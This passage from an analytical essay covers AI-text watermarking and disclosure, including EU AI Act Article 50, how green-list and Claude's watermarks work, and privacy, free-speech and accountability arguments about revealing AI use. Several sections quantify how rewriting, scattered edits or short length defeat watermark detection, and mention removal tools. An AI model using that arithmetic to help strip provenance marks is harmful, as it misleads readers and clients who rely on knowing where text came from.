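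The exemptions are wide. Providers needn't mark output if the AI only helps with standard editing, if it doesn't substantially change the user's input, or if the law authorises the system for detecting crime. The Commission also excludes source code and very short strings of characters from the marking rule. Deployers needn't label text if someone is legally responsible for publishing it and either a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act, though freelancers do.

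A consultant who drafts a client's report with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, or her firm is if she works for one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, add that a client who commissions work but has no control over how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Article 50 doesn't oblige the consultant to tell her client about the chatbot, because a private report isn't published to inform the public. If a government client published the report, as Australia's government did with Deloitte's, a proper human review would still exempt the text from labelling. The Act thus leaves employers and universities to make the rules for most of the AI assistance that people conceal at work or in class. It affects these people mainly by requiring the provider to mark the chatbot's text, whether or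 not the user wants this.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). Providers that fail to mark it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished when the December deadline arrived, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

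### The code of practice

Because the standards are unfinished, providers rely on a voluntary code. Independent experts wrote it in a process that the AI Office organised, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission has judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, though, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, and Information Age, an Australian technology publication, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules.

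Three of the code's provisions matter to people who would rather not reveal their AI use. It doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to Search Engine Journal. It restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because the method is less reliable than others, according to the law firm PLMJ. Providers' terms of service must also forbid users to remove watermarks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

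Ball, a documentation engineer, criticises the law on behalf of readers. She calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can comply fully while the person looking at the content learns nothing. A client who reads the consultant's report is in this position, and probably can't use the detector.

### How the green list works

Text watermarks are possible because a language model often has several good ways to continue a sentence. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple watermarking method that uses these choices, known as the green list.

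1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next.
2. A secret key, combined with the token just written, splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes whenever the previous token changes.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of all the green tokens, and the model then picks one in the usual way.
4. A detector with the key later repeats the split at each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

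If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the model becomes a little more likely to write "overcast". The lists change with the preceding word, so readers can't find the pattern by looking for favourite words. When only one word makes sense, its score is so much higher than the others that the small bonus has no effect.

Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens only by chance. Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, γ (the Greek letter gamma) the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the number of green tokens the detector counts. Chance alone would give about γT. The detector measures how far G lies above that, in standard deviations:

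**z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, z is about 4.2, which fewer than 1 in 50,000 human passages would reach. If heavy rewriting lowers the count to about 115, z falls to about 2.1. Roughly 1 in 50 human passages would score that high, so the result is no longer a sound basis for accusing anyone. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any company's system.

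If someone replaced half of the passage, we would expect the green count to fall from 130 to 115. The 100 original tokens would still be 65% green, which gives 65, and about 50 of the new ones would be green by chance. Scattered changes lower the count more per token changed, because each split depends on the previous token and changing one token also spoils the check on the next. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random places, only about 56% of the positions keep both their original token and the one before it, and the count drops to about 117.

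Length matters as much as editing. The next table gives the average z for a passage with 65% green tokens and for one with only 55%, a share that might occur in technical prose that leaves the model few choices.

| Tokens | z if 65% are green | z if 55% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

The score grows with the square root of the length, so a passage must be four times as long to double its score. Text that is 55% green needs nine times as many tokens as text that is 65% green to reach the same score. There is good reason for the code to exempt short text, because a detector run on 50-token emails would either miss most of the AI-written ones or wrongly flag many that people wrote themselves.

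### How Claude's watermark differs

The green list makes some words more likely. Anthropic chose a method meant to avoid this, and explained it on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Suppose Claude gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance. Without a watermark, a random number decides which word it writes. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words. Different preceding words produce a different number, so across many sentences Claude still writes "overcast" about 60% of the time. Someone with the key can work out which choices the key would have produced and check whether the text matches them. Like the green-list detector, this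 check gives only a probability.

Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as dice rolls, and the change gives nobody an advantage. But someone who knows pi and later sees the full list of moves can tell that they probably came from it.

The watermark only works where there is a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so it can't be watermarked. Code usually has to be exact too, so it contains less of a watermark than prose, although comments within code can be watermarked. Because Claude's method uses several preceding words, editing one word should disturb the checks on the next few. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but that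 replacing every word will, and that by then it is "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair for the wording, but replacing the words doesn't change where the ideas came from.

### What three companies had done by early December

| Company | Which text carries a watermark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from all 19 Claude models on its support list, worldwide | Approved organisations |
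| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users, under a rollout announced in October; elsewhere only if customers of its programming interface (API) switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Most of its AI-generated text | A public detector covers images and video |

Anthropic went furthest in watermarking text. It first promised to watermark text from models launched from August onwards, but by early December it had added the watermark to older models too, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the model's word choices are. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The watermark also appears when people use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud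 services.

OpenAI said on 5 October that text watermarking still had "significant limitations", in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Its method, textGrain, also places a statistical signal in the model's word choices. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a setting meant to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It did substantially worse on mathematics. A green-list watermark would have the same 80% detection rate if about 122 of 200 tokens were green, so the count of 130 in the worked example is optimistic.

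The fall to 17% in Rijo's headline also fits the arithmetic of scattered edits. Changing a quarter of the words would be a lot for a proofreader, but not for a consultant adapting a chatbot's draft to her own voice. She could remove most of the watermark by doing her job properly, without meaning to hide anything.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Its new public detector is for images and video (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). OpenAI likewise lets anyone check its images and audio but limits its text detector to approved applicants, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

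### The complaints in August

The loudest dispute was over Claude, whose users could not opt out. In August, several told Business Insider that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, while Anthropic said it had seen no rise in cancellations. Both accounts can be true, because a company with many subscribers could lose a few hundred without a visible change in its monthly cancellations. Those figures also wouldn't include people who were unhappy but stayed.

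Some users thought the watermark would make Claude's writing worse, others worried that it would identify them, and others did not want anyone to be able to tell that they had used AI. A better method could address the first complaint and a strict privacy rule could address the second, but neither would resolve the third, because the watermark is meant to reveal AI use.

### Quality and word choice

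Technology writer John Gruber objected to the watermark on grounds of quality in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He considers it unacceptable for a writing tool to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about the text's origin. Anthropic had promised on its support page that the watermark was imperceptible and left the meaning, quality and readability unchanged, and Gruber judged the company by that promise.

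He is right that the watermark affects which words appear. A sentence that would have ended in "grey" may end in "overcast" because of the key. But without the watermark, the word would have depended on an ordinary random number, and asking Claude the question again might also have changed it. A careful writer may feel that "grey" and "overcast" are not interchangeable, but that objection applies to letting a language model choose the word at all, with or without a watermark.

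Gruber's objection is stronger against the green list, which does push the model towards words it would otherwise use less often. Anthropic's explanation may have led some readers to confuse the two methods, because its answer about code mentions the watermark's "nudge", an odd word for a system supposed to change only the source of the randomness.

The experimental evidence supports Anthropic's position. Google DeepMind applied the watermark to a portion of Gemini's real traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates between marked and unmarked responses. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic also reports no effect in its internal tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade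 AI writing.

Experiments can't rule out a drop in quality too small to detect, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of prose. The better argument is that if the watermark's design leaves every word with the probability it had before, the watermarked text should be as good on average as the unmarked text. Users have to take Anthropic's word that its version works this way, but so far nobody has shown that it doesn't.

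### Proofread and translated writing

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a different problem. If a communications team writes its own press release and uses Claude only to clean up, translate or format it, the release might still carry an AI signature. Readers could then assume that the team had a chatbot write it.

The worry is mostly unfounded for proofreading. Suppose someone writes 1,000 words and an AI system with a green-list watermark corrects 40 of them. The other 960 contain about 480 green words by chance. If 65% of the corrections are green, they add 26, making 506 where chance alone would give 500. The z-score is about 0.4, far too low to indicate a watermark. Anthropic says the same of Claude, which makes very few choices when it returns a text that is almost entirely the user's own.

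Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. If the same 1,000 words were a translation and came out 65% green, z would be about 9.5. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will therefore submit a text that gets much the same result from the detector as one Claude wrote from scratch. Cademartiri objected to the burden that journals' disclosure rules place on non-native speakers. The watermark adds to that burden, and the author can't leave it out as they could a disclosure statement.

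Between these cases, the result depends on how much Claude changed. The law exempts standard editing, but Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, so it also appears in edited text wherever Claude had enough choices to make. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and says that finding one is "not fully conclusive" about where the content came from. A university or employer that treated a detected watermark as proof of ghostwriting would go beyond what the company claims.

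### Whether the watermark identifies the user

Anthropic says that no one could use the watermark or its key to recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the prompts or the person behind them. If these descriptions are accurate, an investigator who found a watermark in a leaked document could learn that Claude had probably worked on it, but not whose account it came from.

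A provider could use a watermark to identify whose text it was reading if it gave each customer a separate key and tried the keys in turn. Anthropic says it doesn't do this, and there is no evidence that it does, but users can't check because the key has to stay secret. Someone who distrusts the company therefore has reason to remain uneasy even if every statement on its page is true.

A watermark can also reveal something private without identifying anyone. If a text already carries its author's name, detecting the watermark links that person to the use of AI. Whether people are entitled to keep that private is part of the wider debate over the private use of tools.

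### The fear of being found out

The risk the watermark poses to someone who conceals AI use depends on who can run the detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. In the earlier model, the watermark therefore raises the student's chance of exposure but for now hardly affects the consultant's, because a university may qualify for access and most private clients won't. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, and a report the consultant sends today will still carry its watermark if the client gets access later.

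A watermark detector should be safer for people who write their own work than an AI-text detector that judges by style. If the key is secret and the method works as intended, human writing will match the watermark only by chance, whatever the writer's first language or habits. The provider can calculate how often that will happen and set the threshold accordingly. In a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays at OpenAI's 1% false-alarm setting would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900. In the green-list example, requiring a z-score of at least 4 would cut false alarms to about 1 in 30,000, but it would miss around four in ten of the AI-written 200-token passages, even if nobody had edited them.

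People who want to conceal AI use can try to remove the watermark, and tools that promise to do this have become popular despite terms of service against it. Some users of these tools may simply dislike having a hidden mark in text they regard as their own.

OpenAI knew years ago that users might object. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a text watermark and a matching detector ready for about a year but was divided over whether to release them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Releasing them seemed responsible, but it could also hurt the business, and some ChatGPT users had said in a survey that they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark. OpenAI didn't release the tool. People may not do what they say in a survey, as Anthropic's report of no rise in cancellations suggests, but OpenAI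 had little to gain by testing this alone, because any customer who cared could have moved to a competitor that didn't mark its text.

Within the EU, a law that binds every provider largely removes that disadvantage. The disadvantage remains elsewhere, because Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide while OpenAI has declined to make its watermark "a global default at launch". An American who cancels Claude over the watermark can switch to ChatGPT and, for now, get text without one.

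## Privacy and surveillance arguments, and the case for accountability

People with nothing to hide from a client or teacher may still object to a watermark or a disclosure rule because they think that how they write is their own business, or that checking up on people does more harm than undisclosed AI use. These two arguments count against different kinds of rule. The arguments for disclosure are mostly about what people need to know before relying on someone else's work.

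### Drafts and questions as private thought

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, uses the term "intellectual privacy" for freedom from surveillance and interference while people make up their minds. In 2015, Richards told Selinger, in *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated*, that people without this freedom become less willing to test new ideas, and that records of reading, thinking and communications deserve special legal protection. The interview is older than ChatGPT, but the argument extends easily to chatbots:

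1. People think more freely when nobody is watching.
2. Asking a chatbot questions and drafting with it are ways of thinking.
3. Therefore, nobody should make people reveal their exchanges with a chatbot, or even that they had any.

In *The state can read your mind*, McCarthy-Jones defends the second premise by arguing that people now do part of their reasoning and remembering on their phones, so some of what is stored there deserves the same protection as thought. Almog found that workers relied less on AI when an evaluator would see it, which gives some support to the first premise.

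But disclosure rules seldom require authors to share their exchanges with a chatbot. A historian has to cite the letters she quotes, but this doesn't entitle readers to see her notebooks. Likewise, an author can disclose that a chatbot drafted her second chapter and keep her questions and discarded drafts private. Because she chose to publish that chapter, readers also have a claim to know about it that they wouldn't have about her private thoughts.

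The argument is much stronger against rules that demand the chats, such as Professor Backer's requirement that students hand over all their prompts and responses. People the user never had in mind can also end up reading saved chats. The digital-rights group EFF argues that the US Constitution already requires the government to get a warrant for chat logs, as it does for letters. But a warrant rule wouldn't stop the other side in a lawsuit from getting them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that no "AI privilege" protects a provider's records, and that a litigant can demand an ordinary person's chats in a divorce or an employment dispute. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), a US judge ruled in early 2026 that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a man's conversations with Claude, even though he had used them to prepare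 for talking to lawyers. An employee who keeps every chat to satisfy a disclosure rule is therefore creating a record that someone could use against her years later.

### Checking how someone worked

The surveillance argument is that an employer or university can't properly enforce a rule about how people write without monitoring the writing process, through keystroke records, saved chats or version histories. A finished text rarely shows how its author wrote it, and AI-text detectors make too many mistakes to settle the question. On this view, if this monitoring does more harm than the hidden AI use, there should be no such rule.

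There is some evidence that monitoring is harmful. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a survey in which workers under heavier automated monitoring more often reported anxiety, injuries and pressure to work faster than was healthy or safe. This is only an association, and dangerous or badly run workplaces may be the ones that monitor most. Much of the monitoring also concerned productivity, and a teacher opening a student's version history once a term is milder than software checking a worker's target every minute.

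Monitoring students as they write also doesn't work very well. A student can read a chatbot's essay on her phone and type it into a monitored document, pausing and making corrections. The keystroke record accurately shows that she typed the essay, but not where the text came from. To catch her, the university would have to monitor her phone as well, so each measure creates a reason for a more intrusive one.

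The weak point in the argument is its assumption that anyone "serious about enforcing" a rule "must watch" people. Journals ask authors about conflicts of interest without inspecting their bank accounts. Many authors answer honestly, and those who don't sometimes get caught when something else goes wrong. Managers can also ask questions. Edward Tian, founder of the AI-detection company GPTZero, told Caldwell that he no longer asks his employees to prove how they used AI, and instead has them explain how they solved a problem.

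With less surveillance, deterring people from hiding AI use requires harsher sanctions. In the earlier model, if the chance of exposure falls from 10% to 5%, the sanction needed to remove the advantage of staying silent rises from 80 points to 180. That is nine times the 20 points lost through exposure itself, and few people would think it fair for failing to disclose the use of a chatbot. An employer that wants neither surveillance nor severe punishments has to accept that some people will break the rule, or reduce what people lose by obeying it.

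### What disclosure reveals about the writer

A person with dyslexia may use AI to fix spelling, and someone writing in a second language may use it to make a letter sound natural. If they have to disclose the help, readers may guess the reason and treat them worse. Opponents of disclosure rules consider it unfair to expose some people to this prejudice and not others, so they conclude that AI assistance should stay private.

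When many people use AI, simply disclosing its use reveals little about disability, but a detailed disclosure can reveal a lot. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 job applicants, 100 are dyslexic, and 80 of them use AI on their applications, as do 450 of the other 900. If everyone who used AI says so, about 15% of them are dyslexic, only slightly more than the 10% among all applicants. But if the form also asks what the AI did, and 60 of the dyslexic applicants and 90 of the others answer "corrected my spelling throughout", an employer could correctly infer a 40% chance that an applicant who gave that answer is dyslexic.

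Even when nobody guesses why someone uses AI, the disclosure rule burdens some people more than others. Most people can avoid the disclosure penalty by writing without AI, but someone who can't write a clean page without it must either accept the penalty every time or break the rule.

Exempting only disabled people from disclosure wouldn't protect their privacy, because claiming the exemption would reveal the disability. Exempting help with spelling, grammar and translation for everyone would avoid this problem, because a dyslexic applicant who declared nothing would look the same as anyone else. Readers would lose some information, however, and in a spelling test or translation course the exemption would cover the skill the teacher wants to measure. In those cases, a disabled student can use the university's ordinary procedure for adjustments, which handles the disability confidentially.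 Privacy is therefore a good reason to leave language help out of most disclosure rules, but it does little to justify hiding an AI-generated analysis.

### Employers who don't disclose their own AI use

Workers asked to disclose their AI use sometimes ask what their employer discloses. Figures in *New Polling*, a press release from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, support them. In its April 2026 survey, 94% of respondents said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Only 7% of employed respondents said their employer had told them how or when it used AI this way, while 70% said it hadn't.

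The 70% is limited evidence of undisclosed monitoring, because it may include employees whose employers don't monitor anyone with AI and so have nothing to disclose. The federation was also campaigning for new protections when it published the results. But undisclosed monitoring does happen. Tyler Desjardins, who founded Pivot Creative Media, told Caldwell that he had found a team member's unapproved and undisclosed use of Claude in the company's network logs. The company hadn't disclosed this monitoring, and the employee had no idea that anyone could see the logs.

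This argument for concealment does not account for the reader's interest in disclosure. A client who gets an AI-drafted report has the same interest in knowing that AI drafted it whether or not the consultant's employer reads her network traffic. The two disclosures also serve different purposes, since workers learn who is watching them from one and readers learn how someone made a piece of work from the other.

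The argument is stronger as a demand for reciprocity. If an employer explains what it monitors, workers can estimate the risk of being honest about using AI. Paula Pinzon, the auditor who thinks workers hide AI mainly out of pride, says disclosure rises when employees know that the company expects AI use and is equally clear about its monitoring. She adds that most companies stay quiet because they bought the monitoring tools before writing a policy, which leaves them with "literally nothing official to disclose". Her evidence is her own experience of audits, and Desjardins' employee, who did become more open, is a single case. Still, telling staff about monitoring takes little effort, and they have a claim to know about it anyway.

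### Compelled and anonymous speech in US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a private employer, journal or games store from requiring disclosure. Under the free-speech argument against disclosure laws, deciding what to leave out is part of speaking, and a mandatory AI label takes that decision away from the speaker. Courts should therefore strike such laws down unless the government has a very good reason for them.

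*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is the natural precedent. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre for leaving her name off leaflets she handed out against a school tax. The Supreme Court held that the state couldn't ban anonymous campaign literature, because leaving out one's name is a choice about content like any other omission. Leaving out a chatbot is only loosely similar. Anonymity shields people with unpopular views from retaliation, whereas most people who hide AI assistance sign the work and want the credit. A writer can also disclose AI use and stay anonymous.

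When a law does compel speech, the outcome often depends on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three of these tests.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech, whenever a law dictates its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws pass |
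| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to its interest and no undue burden; most laws pass |

The scope of *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, has become less certain since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down disclosures that California required of crisis pregnancy centres. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that even a factual statement falls outside *Zauderer* if people disagree about the subject. A federal appeals court upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but courts later struck down warnings about two chemicals because scientists disputed whether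 the chemicals caused cancer.

According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, and mandatory disclaimers were the most common kind. Several have fared badly in court. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for a group of satirists, including the humour website The Babylon Bee, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). California had required AI parodies of politicians to carry a notice saying the material had been manipulated for satire. In many videos, the notice would have filled the whole screen. The judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on a parody "would kill the joke". He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but thought it could rely on defamation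 law, fact-checking and replies from other speakers.

California's offer to drop the size requirement didn't help, because the judge found that the rule would then single out satire for labels while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled. States can therefore lose over how they draft a label law, as well as over requiring a label at all.

A judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported. One plaintiff wanted to publish AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). The Babylon Bee then challenged New Mexico's disclaimer requirement. In its August motion, *Babylon Bee v. Castillo* (2026), the site said it had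 posted a spoof travel advert for the state without the required disclaimer and would never add one.

In the most recent of these rulings, on 16 September, a judge in Montana found that the state's disclaimer rule for negative AI political ads probably violated the First Amendment (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). The order protects only a former state lawmaker and his political action committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. By contrast, in February an appeals court let Minnesota keep enforcing its outright ban on election deepfakes during a lawsuit, partly because a lawmaker had waited 16 months to ask for a halt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

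By contrast, in March 2026 a judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. He also warned that xAI might still win later, and the company has appealed.

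None of these rulings concerns a law that requires ordinary writers to disclose chatbot use. The xAI case is probably the closest guide for a consultant's report, since her client is buying something and knowing about the AI use would help him judge it. A state that required the same disclosure in novels or opinion pieces would probably face strict scrutiny and lose. Sokhansanj and Arnold also see courts informally distinguishing disclosures that explain how a product works from those that undercut the seller's own message. An AI label could count as either, because it states a plain fact about how someone made the work, but experiments show that it often lowers people's opinion of the maker. A challenger could use those experiments to argue that the label is a burden.

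### Why people who rely on the work want to know

The case for accountability begins with the risk to people who rely on a report, who have to decide how far to trust it and what to check. AI makes errors that few careful people would make, such as citing books that don't exist, and its fluent prose makes them hard to notice. Readers are therefore safer if they know where AI contributed.

Like the overworked reviewers at the SODA conference, a client may not have time to check everything. Suppose a chatbot supplied ten of a report's 40 references, and each of those ten has a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for each of the rest. A client who can check only ten references would find about 0.3 errors on average by picking at random, and 1 by picking the chatbot's. Knowing which references came from the chatbot would therefore help the client find about three times as many errors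 in the same time. A line saying "AI was used in this report" wouldn't show the client which references to check, so this argument supports only specific disclosures.

Another argument for disclosure is that hiding AI use misleads people about what they are paying for or measuring. A client who pays by the hour is buying time, and a teacher who marks an essay is measuring what a student can do, but AI can supply the product without the time or the skill. Pinzon told Caldwell that when staff submit AI-assisted work as fully human, "performance data stops measuring human capability", and companies promote people for expertise they may not have. A client who agreed a fixed price for a result often does get what he paid for, so the contract matters. A student can't use that defence, because her essay has value to the teacher only as evidence of what she has learned.

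Hiding AI use may also hurt competitors. For example, two copywriters might bid for the same job. One writes everything herself and needs ten hours. The other needs two hours with a chatbot but lets the client assume ten, so he can undercut her and still earn more per hour. If the client would have paid extra for human writing, the second copywriter's silence takes that choice away from the client, and the first copywriter loses the job. She has no such complaint if he discloses his AI use and the client hires him anyway, because any better tool lets its user undercut others, and copywriters have no right to protection from faster rivals.

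Errors also need to be traceable. Boles mentions an author who wrote a book about truth in the age of AI and acknowledged using AI only after the New York Times found misattributed or fabricated quotations in it. Readers who learn that AI was used have a reason to check all the other quotations, whereas they might otherwise have dismissed a single bad quotation as a slip. A private record would serve the same purpose as a public label, as long as the author kept one and produced it when an error was found. The record needn't contain the chats, because a note of which tool did which task would be enough to trace most errors and would give a hostile lawyer very little to use.

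### Whether taking responsibility is enough

JACC's editor and others who oppose mandatory disclosure of writing help reply that the person who signs the work answers for every word, so it doesn't matter how they produced it.

This argument is convincing where other people can check the work's quality. If a program passes thorough tests, or a bilingual colleague approves a translation, the buyer learns little more from knowing who or what produced it. The argument is less convincing where errors surface late or the responsible person can't make up for them. Deloitte was still around to refund part of its fee, but a freelancer who expects to be working for someone else by the time errors are found has much less to fear. Some people also sign work they couldn't defend. In a survey by the training company TalentLMS, which Caldwell cites, 29% of employees said they had delivered work they couldn't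 fully explain if asked. That figure isn't limited to AI-assisted work, but half the employees also said AI helps them finish tasks without understanding the process.

The argument that taking responsibility is enough fails when a text is meant to show its writer's effort, skill or sincerity. A student can take full responsibility for a chatbot's essay, correct every mistake and accept whatever mark it gets, but the essay still won't show whether she can write one.

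A case from Caldwell's feature falls in between. A team lead prepared data with AI without telling the manager, who began praising the whole group as its output rose. The lead saw no need to mention the AI, because the output belonged to the team and "they still put in the work". If the manager only wanted the data sooner, the lead had a point. If the manager was also deciding whom to promote, or how many people the next project needed, the manager misunderstood why output had risen, and the lead's taking responsibility for the data would not correct that.

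### Rules between silence and a public label

A rule can require people to disclose AI use only when asked, which suits the many freelancers who already do this. But recipients rarely suspect AI use, so they rarely think to ask, and asking can sound like an accusation. The rule works best if an institution asks everyone the same question, as some journals do at submission.

Disclosing which tasks AI helped with tells readers much more than a yes or no. Nielsen Norman Group's review of the research supports this approach, because audiences react to what the AI did and how much it contributed. The review also suggests that fear of a penalty for disclosing is sometimes exaggerated. In one experiment, strangers read a message and decided how much real money to send its author, and a label saying that AI had helped with the message did not change the amount. The drawback of listing tasks is that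 the details can hint at a writer's disability or first language.

Confidential disclosure to an editor, or someone in a similar position, avoids that problem and protects the author from readers' prejudice, but readers then have to trust the editor to act on what matters. Editors can have prejudices too, so it helps if the person who receives the disclosure doesn't decide whether to accept the work.

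The remaining option is to require disclosure only where someone relies on human authorship. This fits the accountability arguments most closely because it covers the student's essay but not the tested program. However, writers have to guess whether readers rely on human authorship, and they have an interest in guessing that readers don't. Clients and teachers can remove most of this doubt by saying in advance what they want a human to do.

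### A condolence letter, a medical paper and a job application

| Rule | Condolence letter | Medical paper | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Hardly anyone would ask | Works if the journal asks every author | Honest applicants may lose to liars |
| By task | Separates translating a feeling from inventing one | Separates analysis from polishing | May hint at a disability |
| In confidence | There is no editor | Protects authors who need language help | A recruiter could keep it from whoever chooses |
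| Where someone relies on human authorship | Applies, because the letter is a sign of care | Applies to the scientific judgment, seldom to the prose | Applies if the letter tests writing |

The privacy argument is strongest for condolence letters, which no institution has any business regulating. The sincerity argument is also strongest here, because a condolence letter has almost no use except to show that its writer cares. Boles describes an anonymous confession from someone who had AI draft messages to a friend after a breakup because they couldn't think of anything nice to say about the boyfriend. The friend probably took the kind words as the writer's own view. A footnote admitting to the chatbot would be honest but would spoil the comfort, so it is better to write less and mean it. It is different if someone writes down her own memories of the dead man and has a chatbot put them into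 good English, because the feeling and the memories are hers and his widow isn't misled about anything that matters to her.

For the medical paper, a combination of public and confidential disclosure works best. The methods section should describe any AI used for data or analysis, because doctors may treat patients based on the results and other researchers may want to repeat the work. The researchers can report help with the English to the journal in confidence, which protects non-native speakers and still gives the editor a starting point for investigating if the text turns out to contain invented references. They should also keep a short record of which tools they used for what. Drafting the discussion section goes beyond polishing, because that section tells doctors what the results mean, so readers should know if AI drafted it.

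Job applications are the hardest case. An employer has good reason to treat a cover letter as a writing sample when hiring a copywriter, but almost none when hiring a warehouse worker. An employer that asks every applicant about AI can't check the answers, so applicants who truthfully say yes compete with others who falsely say no. Asking why someone needed the help could also lead the applicant to reveal a disability, which US law generally forbids employers to ask about before making a job offer. Employers may also use AI to sort applications, and those that do should say so if they ask applicants about their own use.

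An employer that needs to know whether applicants can write would do better to set a short supervised exercise, with adjustments for disabled applicants, and let everyone prepare the cover letter however they like. The exercise measures the skill directly, and the employer watches applicants for half an hour, with their knowledge, instead of trying to work out how they wrote a letter at home. But the exercise costs money, and an employer with 2,000 applicants will need a cheaper way to choose who takes it.

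## What widespread concealment does to rules based on provenance

An employer can watch applicants write for half an hour, but people looking at news photos or reading a stranger's article can't watch anyone make them. Lawmakers have tried to help such readers with rules based on provenance. These rules rely on a chain of five steps:

1. The AI tool marks its output.
2. The mark survives editing, copying and upload.
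3. The platform reads the mark and shows a label.
4. The user declares AI content that the marks miss.
5. The audience understands what a label means, and what it means when there isn't one.

The first three steps all have to work for the same file. If each worked 80% of the time, independently, only about half of AI content (0.8³, or 51%) would get a label. User declarations could cover the rest, but some users want to hide their AI use.

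### Signed records in files

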